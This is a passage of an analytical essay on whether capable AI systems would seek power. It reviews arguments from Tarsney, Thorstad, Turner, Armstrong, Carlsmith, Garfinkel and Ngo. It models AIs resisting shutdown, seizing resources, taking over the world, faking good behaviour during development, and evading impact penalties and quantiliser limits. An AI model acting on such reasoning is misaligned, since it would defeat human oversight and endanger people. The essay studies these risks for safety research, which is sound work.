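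Tarsney's view is more natural for an agent that cares only about paperclips, and not about its own conduct. Gallow's allows for an agent that dislikes some ways of getting what it wants. Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power, and points out that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is just as likely to be attracted to power. Such preferences would therefore make predictions less certain, but might not remove a bias towards power.

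The table has a serious gap, because real options usually involve trade-offs, and when they do, X and Y may not stand in any of these relations. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can fill this gap and also predict what agents with randomly generated goals will do.

We can work through an example from his proof using ten outcomes. Under one option, the agent rules out one outcome and gets one of the other nine, each with a probability of 1/9. Under the other option, it raises the probability of one outcome to 1/4, and each of the other nine has a probability of 1/12.

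An agent that is easy to please might give a utility of 1 to nine of the ten outcomes and 0 to the last. It would prefer to strike out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with about 0.92 if it boosts a good one. An agent that is hard to please might give a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to all the others. It would prefer to boost the outcome it likes, which gives it an expected utility of 0.25, compared with 0.11 if it strikes out one of the others. Which kind of power a random agent would prefer therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

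The gap matters less when an agent could get *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, because the agent can choose the outcome it likes most, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an agent with a good chance of controlling almost everything.

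The argument that many possible goals favour gaining power predicts less about an agent in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people control only part of what happens. Pursuing power there is risky and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet and carefree one.

One agent can also have more power without another having less. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that whatever any one of them suggests always prevails, so each has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power would also want to disempower others.

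### When power is risky

None of these results establishes in general how often a random agent would seek power when the attempt might fail, which is the most practical question. The answer can vary enormously. Suppose an agent can settle for one of ten outcomes that people allow it, or try to seize resources that would let it choose among 1,000 others. If the attempt had no drawbacks and were certain to succeed, the probability that a random goal would favour it would be 1,000/1,010, or about 99%.

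Now suppose the attempt fails half the time, and people shut the agent down when it does. If every outcome, including shutdown, has a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the probability falls to about 18%. The best of the ten permitted outcomes is worth about 0.9 on average, and an attempt with an even chance of shutdown is rarely worth more.

The result is very different if the agent values few outcomes. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. There is then about a 90% chance that all ten permitted outcomes are worthless, while the other 1,000 almost certainly include one worth 1. The agent therefore makes the attempt about 90% of the time, even though the risk is the same as before and both measures treat all outcomes alike.

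Hostile treatment by people would also strengthen an AI system's incentive to seize power. Suppose the values are uniform again, but people shut the agent down half the time even if it settles for what they allow. Both choices now carry the same risk of shutdown, so the agent loses nothing by making the attempt, and the probability returns to 99%. If people instead let a cooperative agent choose safely among 100 outcomes, the probability falls to about 2%.

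One could reply to Gallow that he should model an agent over many time steps, since resources gathered early stay useful. If each step spent gathering doubled the number of available outcomes, an agent that started with ten would have 10,240 after ten steps. The great majority of random goals would then favour gathering, if it were safe and the agent were patient.

But dangers also accumulate over many steps. If each step carried a 5% risk of shutdown, the agent would have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten steps. A model with more steps would therefore strengthen the case for seeking resources only if the extra options were worth the extra risk, which again depends on how we draw the goal.

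### From useful power to the loss of human control

Thorstad's bank-robbery example was meant to show that an agent can find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the stronger claim that many agents would disempower humanity to gain power. He points out that hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. Fear of failure only partly explains this, since most people don't find world domination appealing.

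Some writers argue for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by saying that AI systems will be *misaligned*, meaning they will have goals people don't want them to have. Thorstad replies that the size of the error matters. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would endanger nobody. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

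He makes a similar criticism of Turner's theorems, which he says address the wrong premise. They concern whether an agent would resist shutdown. Resisting shutdown is important if the agent is already trying to disempower people, because they might otherwise stop it, but it doesn't show that the agent would try to disempower them. An agent could want to stay switched on to benefit humanity or save the whales.

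This criticism is correct about what Turner and colleagues proved, but it may separate the two issues too sharply. An agent might avoid shutdown by disabling people, as Russell's coffee robot did. How much power it must take depends on its situation. It might only have to copy itself to another computer, or it might have to disable everyone who could interfere.

Thorstad also asks whether designers could easily remove the threat. Suppose they replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If there are 98 states in Dreamland and two outside it, and we draw their values independently, there is a 98% chance that a random goal favours entering Dreamland.

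Either most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger has an easy solution, or they would notice that its states are all much alike and treat it as another form of shutdown. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer. But if an agent can treat 98 states as one, we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state is no longer convincing.

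A defender of the theorems could say that many goals depend on differences among the states outside Dreamland, but not on differences among the states inside it. This is plausible, since a working machine could affect far more of the world than one that only counts sheep. But it is a claim about which goals are likely, and we can't derive it by shuffling rewards.

### What changes with the measure

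In the smallest case, suppose B and C differ only in some detail, so that an agent that likes one usually likes the other. If all three values follow the same normal distribution and B's and C's have a correlation of 0.9, the move that keeps both open is best only 55% of the time instead of 67%. If the agent can't tell B and C apart, the figure is 50%. Extra options make gaining power more likely to be the best move only to the extent that agents might care about the differences between them.

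The measure can also favour a particular outcome. Suppose designers have tried to make shutdown attractive, so that its value lies between 0.5 and 1, while the values of B and C still lie between 0 and 1. The agent then prefers to keep running only 42% of the time. But if it has 99 other options instead of two, it prefers to keep running 98% of the time, because at least one of them will probably be worth nearly 1. Careful design can therefore fail when the agent has many other options with independent values. If the designers could make shutdown worth more than 1, the agent would prefer it however many other options it had.

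Thorstad's example of an old lady crossing the road illustrates the same point with a human agent. Thorstad values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways of assigning these numbers to the four actions, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. This doesn't show that he nearly became a criminal, because the way he acquired his values made most of those arrangements very unlikely. Adding more crimes to the list would hardly change this.

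Thorstad calls the shuffles "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. The shuffles would be evidence about its behaviour if it could easily have acquired the rearranged values instead. Turner's theorems don't model how an agent learns its values, so they can't establish whether it could have.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that their use of "most" gives every shuffle in an orbit equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others in practice. They also say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which is a reason not to treat the choice as random, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The mathematics can't establish how closely the goals of real systems resemble a random draw, because that depends on how engineers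 build them.

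## Whether a capable mind would maximise without limit

Step 1 of the argument is that a capable mind would be a maximiser. The later steps hold only if it would also always gain from having more, as the company's program did from more factory land. A capable mind might not fit this description, either because it doesn't maximise anything or because it maximises something it can get enough of.

### The coherence argument

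Omohundro describes a traveller whose preferences between three cities form a cycle, and who can therefore go on buying tickets forever. The *coherence argument* generalises from cases like this. An agent with inconsistent preferences is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*, a series of choices that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. A sufficiently advanced agent would avoid such strategies, so its preferences would be consistent, and it would therefore act as if it were maximising expected utility. In Yudkowsky's version, we shouldn't expect to find inconsistencies in a much smarter agent, because it could have spotted any that we could.

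A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern links consistency to maximising. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries meet four conditions. *Completeness* means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out cycles like the traveller's. *Independence* means that if you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water. *Continuity* means that if you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to water, some gamble between tea and water is better than being sure of getting coffee, and some other gamble between them is worse.

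Rohin Shah, who led the work on the robot and the vase, replied that this tells us almost nothing about how an agent will behave. Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ the robot's next action, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot does in fact take action } a \text{ after } h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

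The robot maximises this function perfectly. Nobody can exploit it, since it never gives up anything it prefers, and it has no use for money or power. We can construct a function like this for any behaviour, so the fact that an agent maximises expected utility can't by itself be a reason for alarm. Shah adds that if an agent could predict the world with certainty, the conditions about gambles would hardly matter and the theorem would require little more than transitivity, which would be a very odd basis for inferring human extinction.

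A forum reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tries to explain that connection. She points out that Shah's argument is about what coherence logically rules out, whereas we want to know which behaviour it makes more likely. She also thinks that whether an agent is coherent depends on what happens inside it. For example, two parked cars may look the same from outside, though the couple in the first are happy to sit there and the couple in the second are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the argument is over.

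Grace's example of a machine in the second position is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 for less than you could have had for $5. If the assistant really wants you to have a good membership and to save money, but weighs these aims differently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to become more consistent, although an observer could always say that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. She expects such changes to make an agent more forceful on average because it stops undoing its own work, as a company would get more done if it stopped rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

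She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent and haven't done so. An attempt to repair an inconsistency may also fail. A later essay, Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and lowers its value for oranges until the two are equal. It now prefers bananas to oranges, so its preferences still form a cycle.

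Other critics of Shah think that training would remove preferences like the twitching robot's. If developers reward a program for its results, a program that keeps paying to go round in circles will score badly, whatever elaborate history it might be said to prefer. This is a good reason to expect some machines to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train them and doesn't follow from the theorem. Shah agrees that people are likely to build machines that pursue goals, and argues only that the coherence argument can't prove it.

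### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument. He says no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about such strategies. Other theorems are, but they either constrain only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete.

Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. It probably wouldn't, in which case you have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

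An agent with gaps in its preferences can make trades that leave it worse off. It might swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, since it prefers neither, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. But its preferences don't require the second swap. Thornley proposes that such an agent could refuse any option it likes less than one it has already turned down, in which case it would keep the album. He argues that this rule protects the agent from every trap of this kind and never requires it to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences contain no cycles and it can foresee the choices ahead.

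A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems*, the post in which Thornley made this case, replied that Thornley needed stronger arguments against completeness and against other ways of constructing the traps. Thornley's rule seems enough to show that an advanced agent could have incomplete preferences without being foolish. It is less clear how much safer such an agent would be. An agent with a gap in its preferences between eggs and albums could still want as many eggs as possible, and take everyone's land to make them. To make the agent safer, the gaps would have to be in the right places, such as between plans in which people switch it off and plans in which they don't.

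No physical machine maximises perfectly, because the calculations would take far too long. Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser a *pseudo-agent*. A thermostat is a very weak example. She imagines a stronger one that tidies your house by following an enormous list of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would usually leave the house tidy, but it wouldn't search for strange new ways to do so, and none of its rules would lead it to improve itself. She suspects that customers would often prefer a machine like this, because if full maximisers tend to cause havoc when their instructions are slightly wrong, they will also cause small amounts of havoc for their owners. But she expects people to build machines that pursue goals more strongly than is good for society, since other people will suffer some of the harm.

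The coherence argument therefore supports step 1 only weakly. The pressure it describes is of unknown strength, acts on agents that already have something like preferences, and would mostly make those preferences more consistent. This need not make an agent want more, since someone who wants exactly one cup of coffee a day can have perfectly consistent preferences.

### Objectives that an agent can fulfil

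An objective is *bounded* if its value can't rise beyond some level, however much the agent controls. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong used a widget factory to ask whether such objectives avoid the extreme values Russell described. An AI can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by working efficiently, 30 by inventing new methods, 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or $10^{60}$ by taking over the universe. If its objective is to make as many widgets as possible, it will prefer to take over the universe, but if its objective is to make exactly 15, it seems to have no reason to do anything but run an efficient factory.

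Armstrong argues that it does have a reason. Suppose its output is $v$ and its utility is $-(v - 15)^2$, which is 0 when $v$ is 15 and negative otherwise. Machines break and deliveries arrive late, so $v$ varies. The difference $v - 15$ is the sum of $v - \mathbb{E}[v]$, which is the random variation, and $\mathbb{E}[v] - 15$, which is the error in the average. When we square this sum and take the expected value, the cross term disappears because the random variation averages zero, and we get

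$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(v - 15)^2\big] = -\text{Var}(v) - (\mathbb{E}[v] - 15)^2.$$

An ordinary plan can make the second term zero. But the AI also wants to make the variance as small as possible, which pushes a quantity that nobody meant it to optimise to an extreme. If two plans both average 15 widgets, one with a standard deviation of 2 scores −4, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores −0.01. To get from the first to the second, the AI might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove anyone who could interfere. Armstrong thinks this leads back to taking over the world, because most nations wouldn't tolerate an AI that was limiting their power.

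The mathematics is correct, but it also limits the incentive. The best possible score is 0, so even total control of the universe could gain the AI at most 4 units over its ordinary plan. If an attempt to take over failed and people shut the factory down, output would be zero and the score would be −225. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 1.8%. An AI that wanted as many widgets as possible would be far more reckless, because it could expect $10^{48}$ widgets from an attempt with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

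Ordinary precautions reduce the incentive further. If a spare machine and a small stockpile cut the standard deviation to 0.5, the AI's score is −0.25. It would then attempt to take over only if the chance of failure was below about 0.1%. A designer could also make the objective less strict, for example by giving the AI a score of 1 for any output between 5 and 25 widgets and 0 otherwise. If its daily output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the AI will miss the range less than once in a million days.

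An objective with no end date is more dangerous. Suppose an AI is certain to succeed at taking over but would lose 100 units once by doing so. The loss wouldn't be worth it for one day's production, but over a year of trying to hit 15 every day, the AI would gain about 1,456 units, so it would take over. If it could take over with no loss and no risk, any improvement would be reason enough, even one from −0.01 to 0. A bounded objective is therefore good protection only when taking over would be a gamble for the AI.

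### The strawberry on the plate

In an online exchange, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and several commenters debated whether even a very modest goal would be safe. One of them argued that the vast majority of possible goals for a superintelligent machine would lead to disaster. His evidence was that every goal people had spelled out in detail seemed to do so, even when they tried hard to find one that didn't. Even the harmless-sounding goal "Place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else" went wrong when they worked through it.

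Ngo answered that this argument proves too much, because he is a general intelligence and could put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe. He conceded that nobody knows how to build that goal into a machine. But nobody knows how to build in a simple utility function either, so he saw no reason to treat unlimited goals as the normal case.

The commenter suggested instead that Ngo is harmless because he shares human values and isn't very powerful. Suppose he woke up as a giant robot on a planet of rather stupid aliens, who told him to put a berry on a plate. If he could easily overpower them and use their computers to rescue his friends on Earth, he wouldn't bother with the berry.

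Ngo is dangerous in this example because he wants to get home. The example therefore shows that a machine given a modest task may have other goals, which is a serious worry about training, but not that the modest goal would be dangerous if the machine had it. For that we need something like Armstrong's argument. If the machine scores 1 when the strawberry is on the plate, and is already 99.9% sure of succeeding, then controlling the world could add at most 0.001 to its expected score. "Then do nothing else" is harder to define, because standing still and switching itself off would leave the world in slightly different states.

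Ngo's last objection was that the argument was circular. He said people assumed that goals are unlimited and concerned only with outcomes, then concluded that it is very hard to find one that isn't. The commenter didn't think he was assuming this, but he agreed that it was the crux of their disagreement and that there was a good chance he was wrong. Ngo's position seems stronger, because the evidence for "the vast majority" was a list of goals that had occurred to a small group of people. Such a list can show that safe goals are hard to write down, but not how rare they are.

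### Designs that do not maximise

Designers could keep the objective and change what the agent does with it. The simplest proposal is *satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon. A satisficer looks for an option that is good enough and stops when it finds one. If 15 widgets are enough, it will accept the efficient factory. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes a related idea, in which the agent has to meet targets on several criteria at once and doesn't maximise any of them.

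However, a satisficer's goal doesn't rule out extreme plans. Taking over the universe would also produce at least 15 widgets, so whether the satisficer does it depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. It might also find that the easiest way to get 15 widgets is to build a second machine that maximises widgets. If the standard is very high, such as a 99.9999% chance of making 15 widgets every day for a century, perhaps only extreme plans will meet it.

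Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser* to deal with this. It starts from a *base distribution*, a set of actions with probabilities that we have reason to trust, such as the plans that human managers would come up with. It ranks these by score and then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. To state this exactly, let $P(x)$ be the probability of action $x$ in the base distribution, and let $M$ be the score that marks off the top fraction. The quantiliser takes $x$ with probability

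$$Q(x) = \begin{cases} P(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ scores above } M, \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ scores below } M. \end{cases}$$

Several actions may tie at exactly $M$. The definition Turner and Tadepalli use divides any remaining probability among these actions in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution.

No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. Suppose the human managers are equally likely to produce any of 10,000 plans, and the highest-scoring one is a catastrophe. A maximiser is certain to choose it. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth has 1,000 plans to choose from, so its chance of picking the catastrophe is 0.1%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. If you take one at random without checking any, you will almost certainly be fine, but a very determined search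 by the wrong standard might pick out the rotten one.

The guarantee depends on a base distribution that contains good plans and very few disastrous ones, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted one would come from. Suppose the earlier agent, which can choose among ten outcomes people allow it or safely seize resources and choose among 1,000 others, has a base distribution that gives all 1,010 outcomes the same probability. For a random goal, about 100 of the 101 outcomes in the top tenth will then involve seizing resources, so the agent is almost as likely to seize power as it was when it maximised. A base distribution of things that people ordinarily do would avoid this, but it would be difficult to build one for tasks that nobody has done.

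Choosing $q$ is also hard. If you want a plan so clever that only one manager in a million would think of it, you need $q$ to be about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a disaster to become a million times more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents of this kind with a threshold set by the designer, and leaves open how an agent could adjust the threshold itself. Small risks also add up. A quantiliser with a 0.1% chance of disaster on each independent decision has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in a thousand decisions.

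*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind survey of safety methods, argues that this sort of weak optimisation is unlikely to be worth the loss of performance, because it holds the agent back at everything, including the planning we want it to do well. The survey is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent optimises. Training that ignores everything after a certain time doesn't encourage the agent to develop elaborate schemes whose benefits come later, and the agent may do just as well on short tasks. Such an agent would have little reason to capture a power station if doing so took three years. But the limit would make the agent worse at long tasks, such as running a company for the next five years.

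### Penalising impact

Designers could also subtract points for the changes an agent makes to the world, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. This *impact penalty* works well with a bounded objective. The widget AI can gain at most 4 units by taking over, so a penalty of 5 would deter it, but no fixed penalty would deter an AI that expected $10^{60}$ widgets.

Impact is hard to measure. If the measure covers land and rivers but not the air, then air is an omitted variable and the original problem remains. If it covers everything, an AI that cures a patient will lose points for everything the patient goes on to do. It could avoid this loss by curing the disease, as instructed, and then making sure the patient died when the disease would have killed them. If the measure instead compared the world with how it was when the AI started, rather than how it would have been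 without the AI, the AI would gain by preventing other people from changing anything.

Turner, whose theorems describe when agents seek power, has proposed a narrower penalty, based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a variety of other goals. This targets the accumulation of power directly, since an agent that seizes a power station becomes able to do many things it couldn't do before. But somebody still has to choose those other goals and decide how large the penalty should be. An agent will sometimes gain power despite a penalty that is too small, and will do nothing useful if the penalty is too large.

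### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs to build a single powerful agent. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, superhuman abilities come from many systems that each perform a particular task. One might design a bridge, another might check the design, and people would decide whether to build it. No system would need a goal beyond its own task.

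Shah has made a similar point about Google Maps, which is very good at planning routes but has no reason to gain resources or stay switched on. A critic replied that Google Maps can plan only within a model that its developers gave it. The critic argued that systems that build their own models of the world would be far more useful, and that any good enough model would include the fact that resources help. The critic also doubted that leaving the decisions to people would help much, because people who follow a plan they can't understand are in effect part of the machine.

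The reply is right that general planners are different from route finders, but a planner could know that resources are useful without having a goal that would lead it to acquire them. The greater problem for Drexler's model is that people may not be content with separate services. Grace explains that a machine that pursues goals is worth money because you can give it an objective and it will work out what needs doing as well as do it. With a set of services, somebody still has to decide what needs doing, and a company that automates those decisions will have connected the services into something like an agent.

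One forum commenter described how a chess program might learn to shut down other software on the same computer without knowing that the software exists. When memory runs out, the operating system may close other programs to free some. A chess program that searches very widely early in a game could trigger this, then use the extra memory to search more deeply and win more often, so training might reinforce the behaviour. The case is hypothetical, and a fixed limit on memory would prevent it, but it suggests that we can't be sure a narrow service will stay within its task just because its objective concerns nothing else.

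### When seeking power is worth it to the agent

These designs and objectives affect different parts of an AI's decision about whether to seek power. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI would decide to seek power in ways its developers didn't intend, which he calls going rogue. The AI must make plans, its plans must control what it does, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider a plan that involves going rogue. Finally, it must care about some outcome in the world over a long enough period for power to be worth having. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might in principle benefit from a second data centre, but it wouldn't have time to steal one.

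Carlsmith thinks developers are on course to meet these conditions, or something close to them, because they are trying to build machines that can run a project or a company. A long time horizon is the least certain condition, since most commercial tasks are fairly short. But an AI might acquire one by accident, for example if it learned to avoid harm and counted harm in the distant future.

Even then, an AI would go rogue only if it preferred that to its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

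We can turn this into a rough formula. Let $p$ be her chance of success, $G$ the value to her of succeeding, $L$ the badness of failing, $C$ her dislike of what she would have to do, and $S$ the value of her present life. She steals the money if

$$pG - (1 - p)L - C > S.$$

Suppose $G$ is 100, $L$ is 100, $C$ is 20 and $S$ is 50. With an even chance of success, the left side is −20, well below $S$, so she stays honest. If she were 99% sure of getting away with it, the left side would be 78 and she would steal, even though her character and salary had not changed.

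The formula also shows why much of the older writing on AI risk could leave out most of these details. It was usually about a superintelligent machine that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. The possibility of failure hardly matters to such a machine, because $p$ is close to 1. Its scruples may not matter much either, because if it dislikes killing, it can look for a way to take over without killing anyone, so $C$ may be close to zero. The only remaining question is whether $G$ is greater than $S$, and for that, controlling the whole world only has to be slightly better for its goals than the best it could do otherwise. A bounded objective, which keeps $G$ close to $S$, is therefore much more useful against a machine that might fail.

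Carlsmith thinks the case for expecting a machine to go rogue is much less clear if it lacks such an overwhelming advantage, and that we would have more ways to prevent it. People teach children that stealing is wrong and also lock their doors, so they don't have to rely on their neighbours being trustworthy with unlimited power. Similarly, developers could combine several measures, none of which would have to be perfect. They could give an AI goals that it can largely achieve by cooperating, make it averse to deception, and improve the security that would stop it if it tried to go rogue.

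Whether the first superintelligent machine would have an overwhelming advantage therefore matters to step 1 as well as the later steps. Carlsmith considers such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI improves very fast, but far from certain. Slightly weaker systems would exist by then, in the same company and in rival ones, and people could use them to improve security and watch for signs of trouble. He warns that if powerful AI systems are the main check on one another, people will be safe only as long as those systems don't work together against them or separately stop following instructions.

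## How far a claim about possible minds supports a prediction about built ones

Step 6 of the argument is an inference from what is true of most possible minds to what people will probably build. Suppose the earlier steps are right, so that nearly every goal a capable machine could have would lead it to take what people need. The inference could still fail, because engineers don't pick designs at random.

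### Aeroplanes with their windows shut

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, made this objection in a 2020 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. He pointed out that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open. If each of an airliner's 100 windows can be open or shut, there are about $10^{30}$ arrangements, and only one has every window shut. Passengers don't worry about this, because nobody designs an airliner by choosing an arrangement at random, so to predict a design we have to look at how it is chosen.

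Garfinkel gave several reasons to think that AI development favours benign designs. Progress is usually gradual, so developers can learn from the failures of weak systems before anyone has a powerful one. Many failures also show up early. He described a firm that trains a robot to clean houses and rewards it only for removing dust. The robot might throw away dusty valuables, or rip open the sofa to get at the dust inside. The firm would then look for a better way to train the robot, perhaps using feedback from people, rather than make the same robot vastly more intelligent. Until it found one, it wouldn't have a robot that could clean a house.

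Much of the older writing on AI risk assumed that engineers would first build an intelligent machine and then give it a goal, possibly the wrong one. If engineers instead have to improve a system's goals and abilities together, they are less likely to end up with a highly capable machine that pursues an absurd goal.

Garfinkel granted that these reasons might not hold. If AI became much more capable in a single jump, developers would have little experience of similar systems to learn from. A system that understood its situation might also behave well during development only because it expected people to change it if it behaved badly.

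An open window is an unusually easy fault to find. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up in the air because repeated pressurisation had cracked their cabins. The manufacturer had tested the design and wanted it to be safe, but engineers understood the fault only after people had died. Aviation recovered and later airliners were better, which is how early feedback is supposed to work. Such feedback would not help if the first failure left nobody able to build the next model.

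### How much selection it takes

Suppose that 99% of the possible designs for a powerful AI are harmful, and that development favours each benign design $r$ times as strongly as each harmful one. The chance of ending up with a harmful design is then

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.01r}.$$

| $r$ | Chance of a harmful design |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

The share of harmful designs equals the probability of harm only when $r$ is 1, meaning that developers in effect pick a design at random. Nobody knows what $r$ is for a powerful AI. If you thought that 1, 99 and 10,000 were equally likely, you would put the chance of harm at 50%, but that number would come from your guesses about $r$.

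The count matters. If only one design in a million were benign, an $r$ of 10,000 would still leave a 99% chance of harm. But selection can be far stronger than that. Only one in $10^{30}$ arrangements of the airliner's 100 windows has them all shut, and a ground crew can achieve it because it can deal with the windows one at a time. If the crew shuts each window with 99.99% reliability, all 100 are shut about 99% of the time.

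Selection reaches this strength when people can see each part of a design and correct it separately. It is much weaker against a fault that doesn't show up in tests, because two designs that behave identically in tests get the same results. And $r$ could be below 1, as it would be if harmful designs made more money than benign ones or did better in developers' tests.

The count therefore refutes the belief that a highly intelligent machine would be safe whatever its designers did. If that were true, there would be hardly any harmful designs to count. But it doesn't give us a probability of catastrophe, or even tell us whether the probability is above or below a half. (Gallow also thinks the support is weak, for the separate reason that random desires have only slight biases.)

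### The classic theses as claims about training

In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (2021), Richard Ngo applied the same criticism to the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Bostrom's versions are about which minds and goals are possible, but Ngo wanted to know which ones are likely to result from machine learning, the method developers now use to make AI systems.

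Other writers have complained that people blur this distinction. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes people defending the modest claim that intelligence and bad motives can go together, then relying on the much bolder claim that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated. *The Obliqueness Thesis* points out that every combination of intelligence and goal might exist mathematically, while some are much more natural and likely than others.

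Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* also describes a version of intermediate strength, which it calls the strong form. In this version, having an agent pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal. Suppose an alien offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, so a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake shouldn't have any either. This is a good reason to think that such a mind needn't be stupid, but it doesn't show how anyone would come to build one.

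Garfinkel suggested that people who argued from the orthogonality thesis to danger were also assuming something about the process of development, which Garfinkel called the *process orthogonality thesis*. Ngo uses this suggestion to connect the orthogonality thesis to how systems are built, and words the assumption more precisely. In Ngo's version, one part of development makes the system intelligent and another gives it goals, and developers can vary either part greatly without much affecting how well the other works.

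The assumption holds for some programs. Many game-playing programs search through possible moves and score the resulting positions. If you reverse the sign of every score, such a program becomes extremely good at losing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was different because its designers had built in many rules of thumb about winning. They would have had to rewrite those rules to make it equally good at anything else.

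In machine learning, a system usually gets its goals and its abilities from the same data and feedback. If developers reward it only for a trivial task, it won't become intelligent, so this kind of training can't produce an intelligent system with some goals. This supports Garfinkel's view. But Ngo also describes two-stage training, in which a system first learns from an enormous amount of text and developers then use feedback to shape what it tries to do. He thinks it is conceivable that most of the abilities come from the first stage and most of the goals from the second, though the extent to which this is true is an open empirical question. Developers train language models in roughly these two stages, so Garfinkel's point about goals and abilities may be weakest for the systems that matter most at present.

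Even if goals and abilities develop together, the goals that tend to come with high ability might be dangerous. Ngo therefore proposes replacing instrumental convergence with the claim that training in a wide range of environments would lead a very capable system to pursue certain goals, such as gaining resources.

A system could come to seek resources in two ways. It might have some other goal and work out that resources would help achieve it, as Bostrom and Omohundro described. Or training might make acquiring resources a goal in itself, because systems with that goal score better. Humans probably acquired some of their desires in this second way, such as a hungry child's desire to eat, which doesn't depend on wanting descendants.

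Ngo predicts that systems trained on hard enough tasks in rich enough environments will come to value survival, resources, knowledge and power for their own sake. He also explains where this might fail. Training environments differ from the real world, so a system might have no chance to improve itself during training. It then wouldn't learn to value self-improvement, though it might later work out that it was useful. Training also works through small changes, so it is unlikely to teach a system a habit it would rarely stumble upon, such as tampering with its own reward. If other AI systems provide much of the feedback, it is hard to predict what that feedback will favour.

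Ngo's version is much easier to test than a claim about all possible goals, because it is about environments that people could set up. But it needs its own evidence. In the calculation, Ngo's version is a reason $r$ might be below 1, while Garfinkel gives reasons $r$ might be well above 1. A training environment could easily have both effects on $r$ at once, by rewarding a system for gathering resources and penalising it whenever it harmed anybody to get them.

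### The loaded die and the unknown planet

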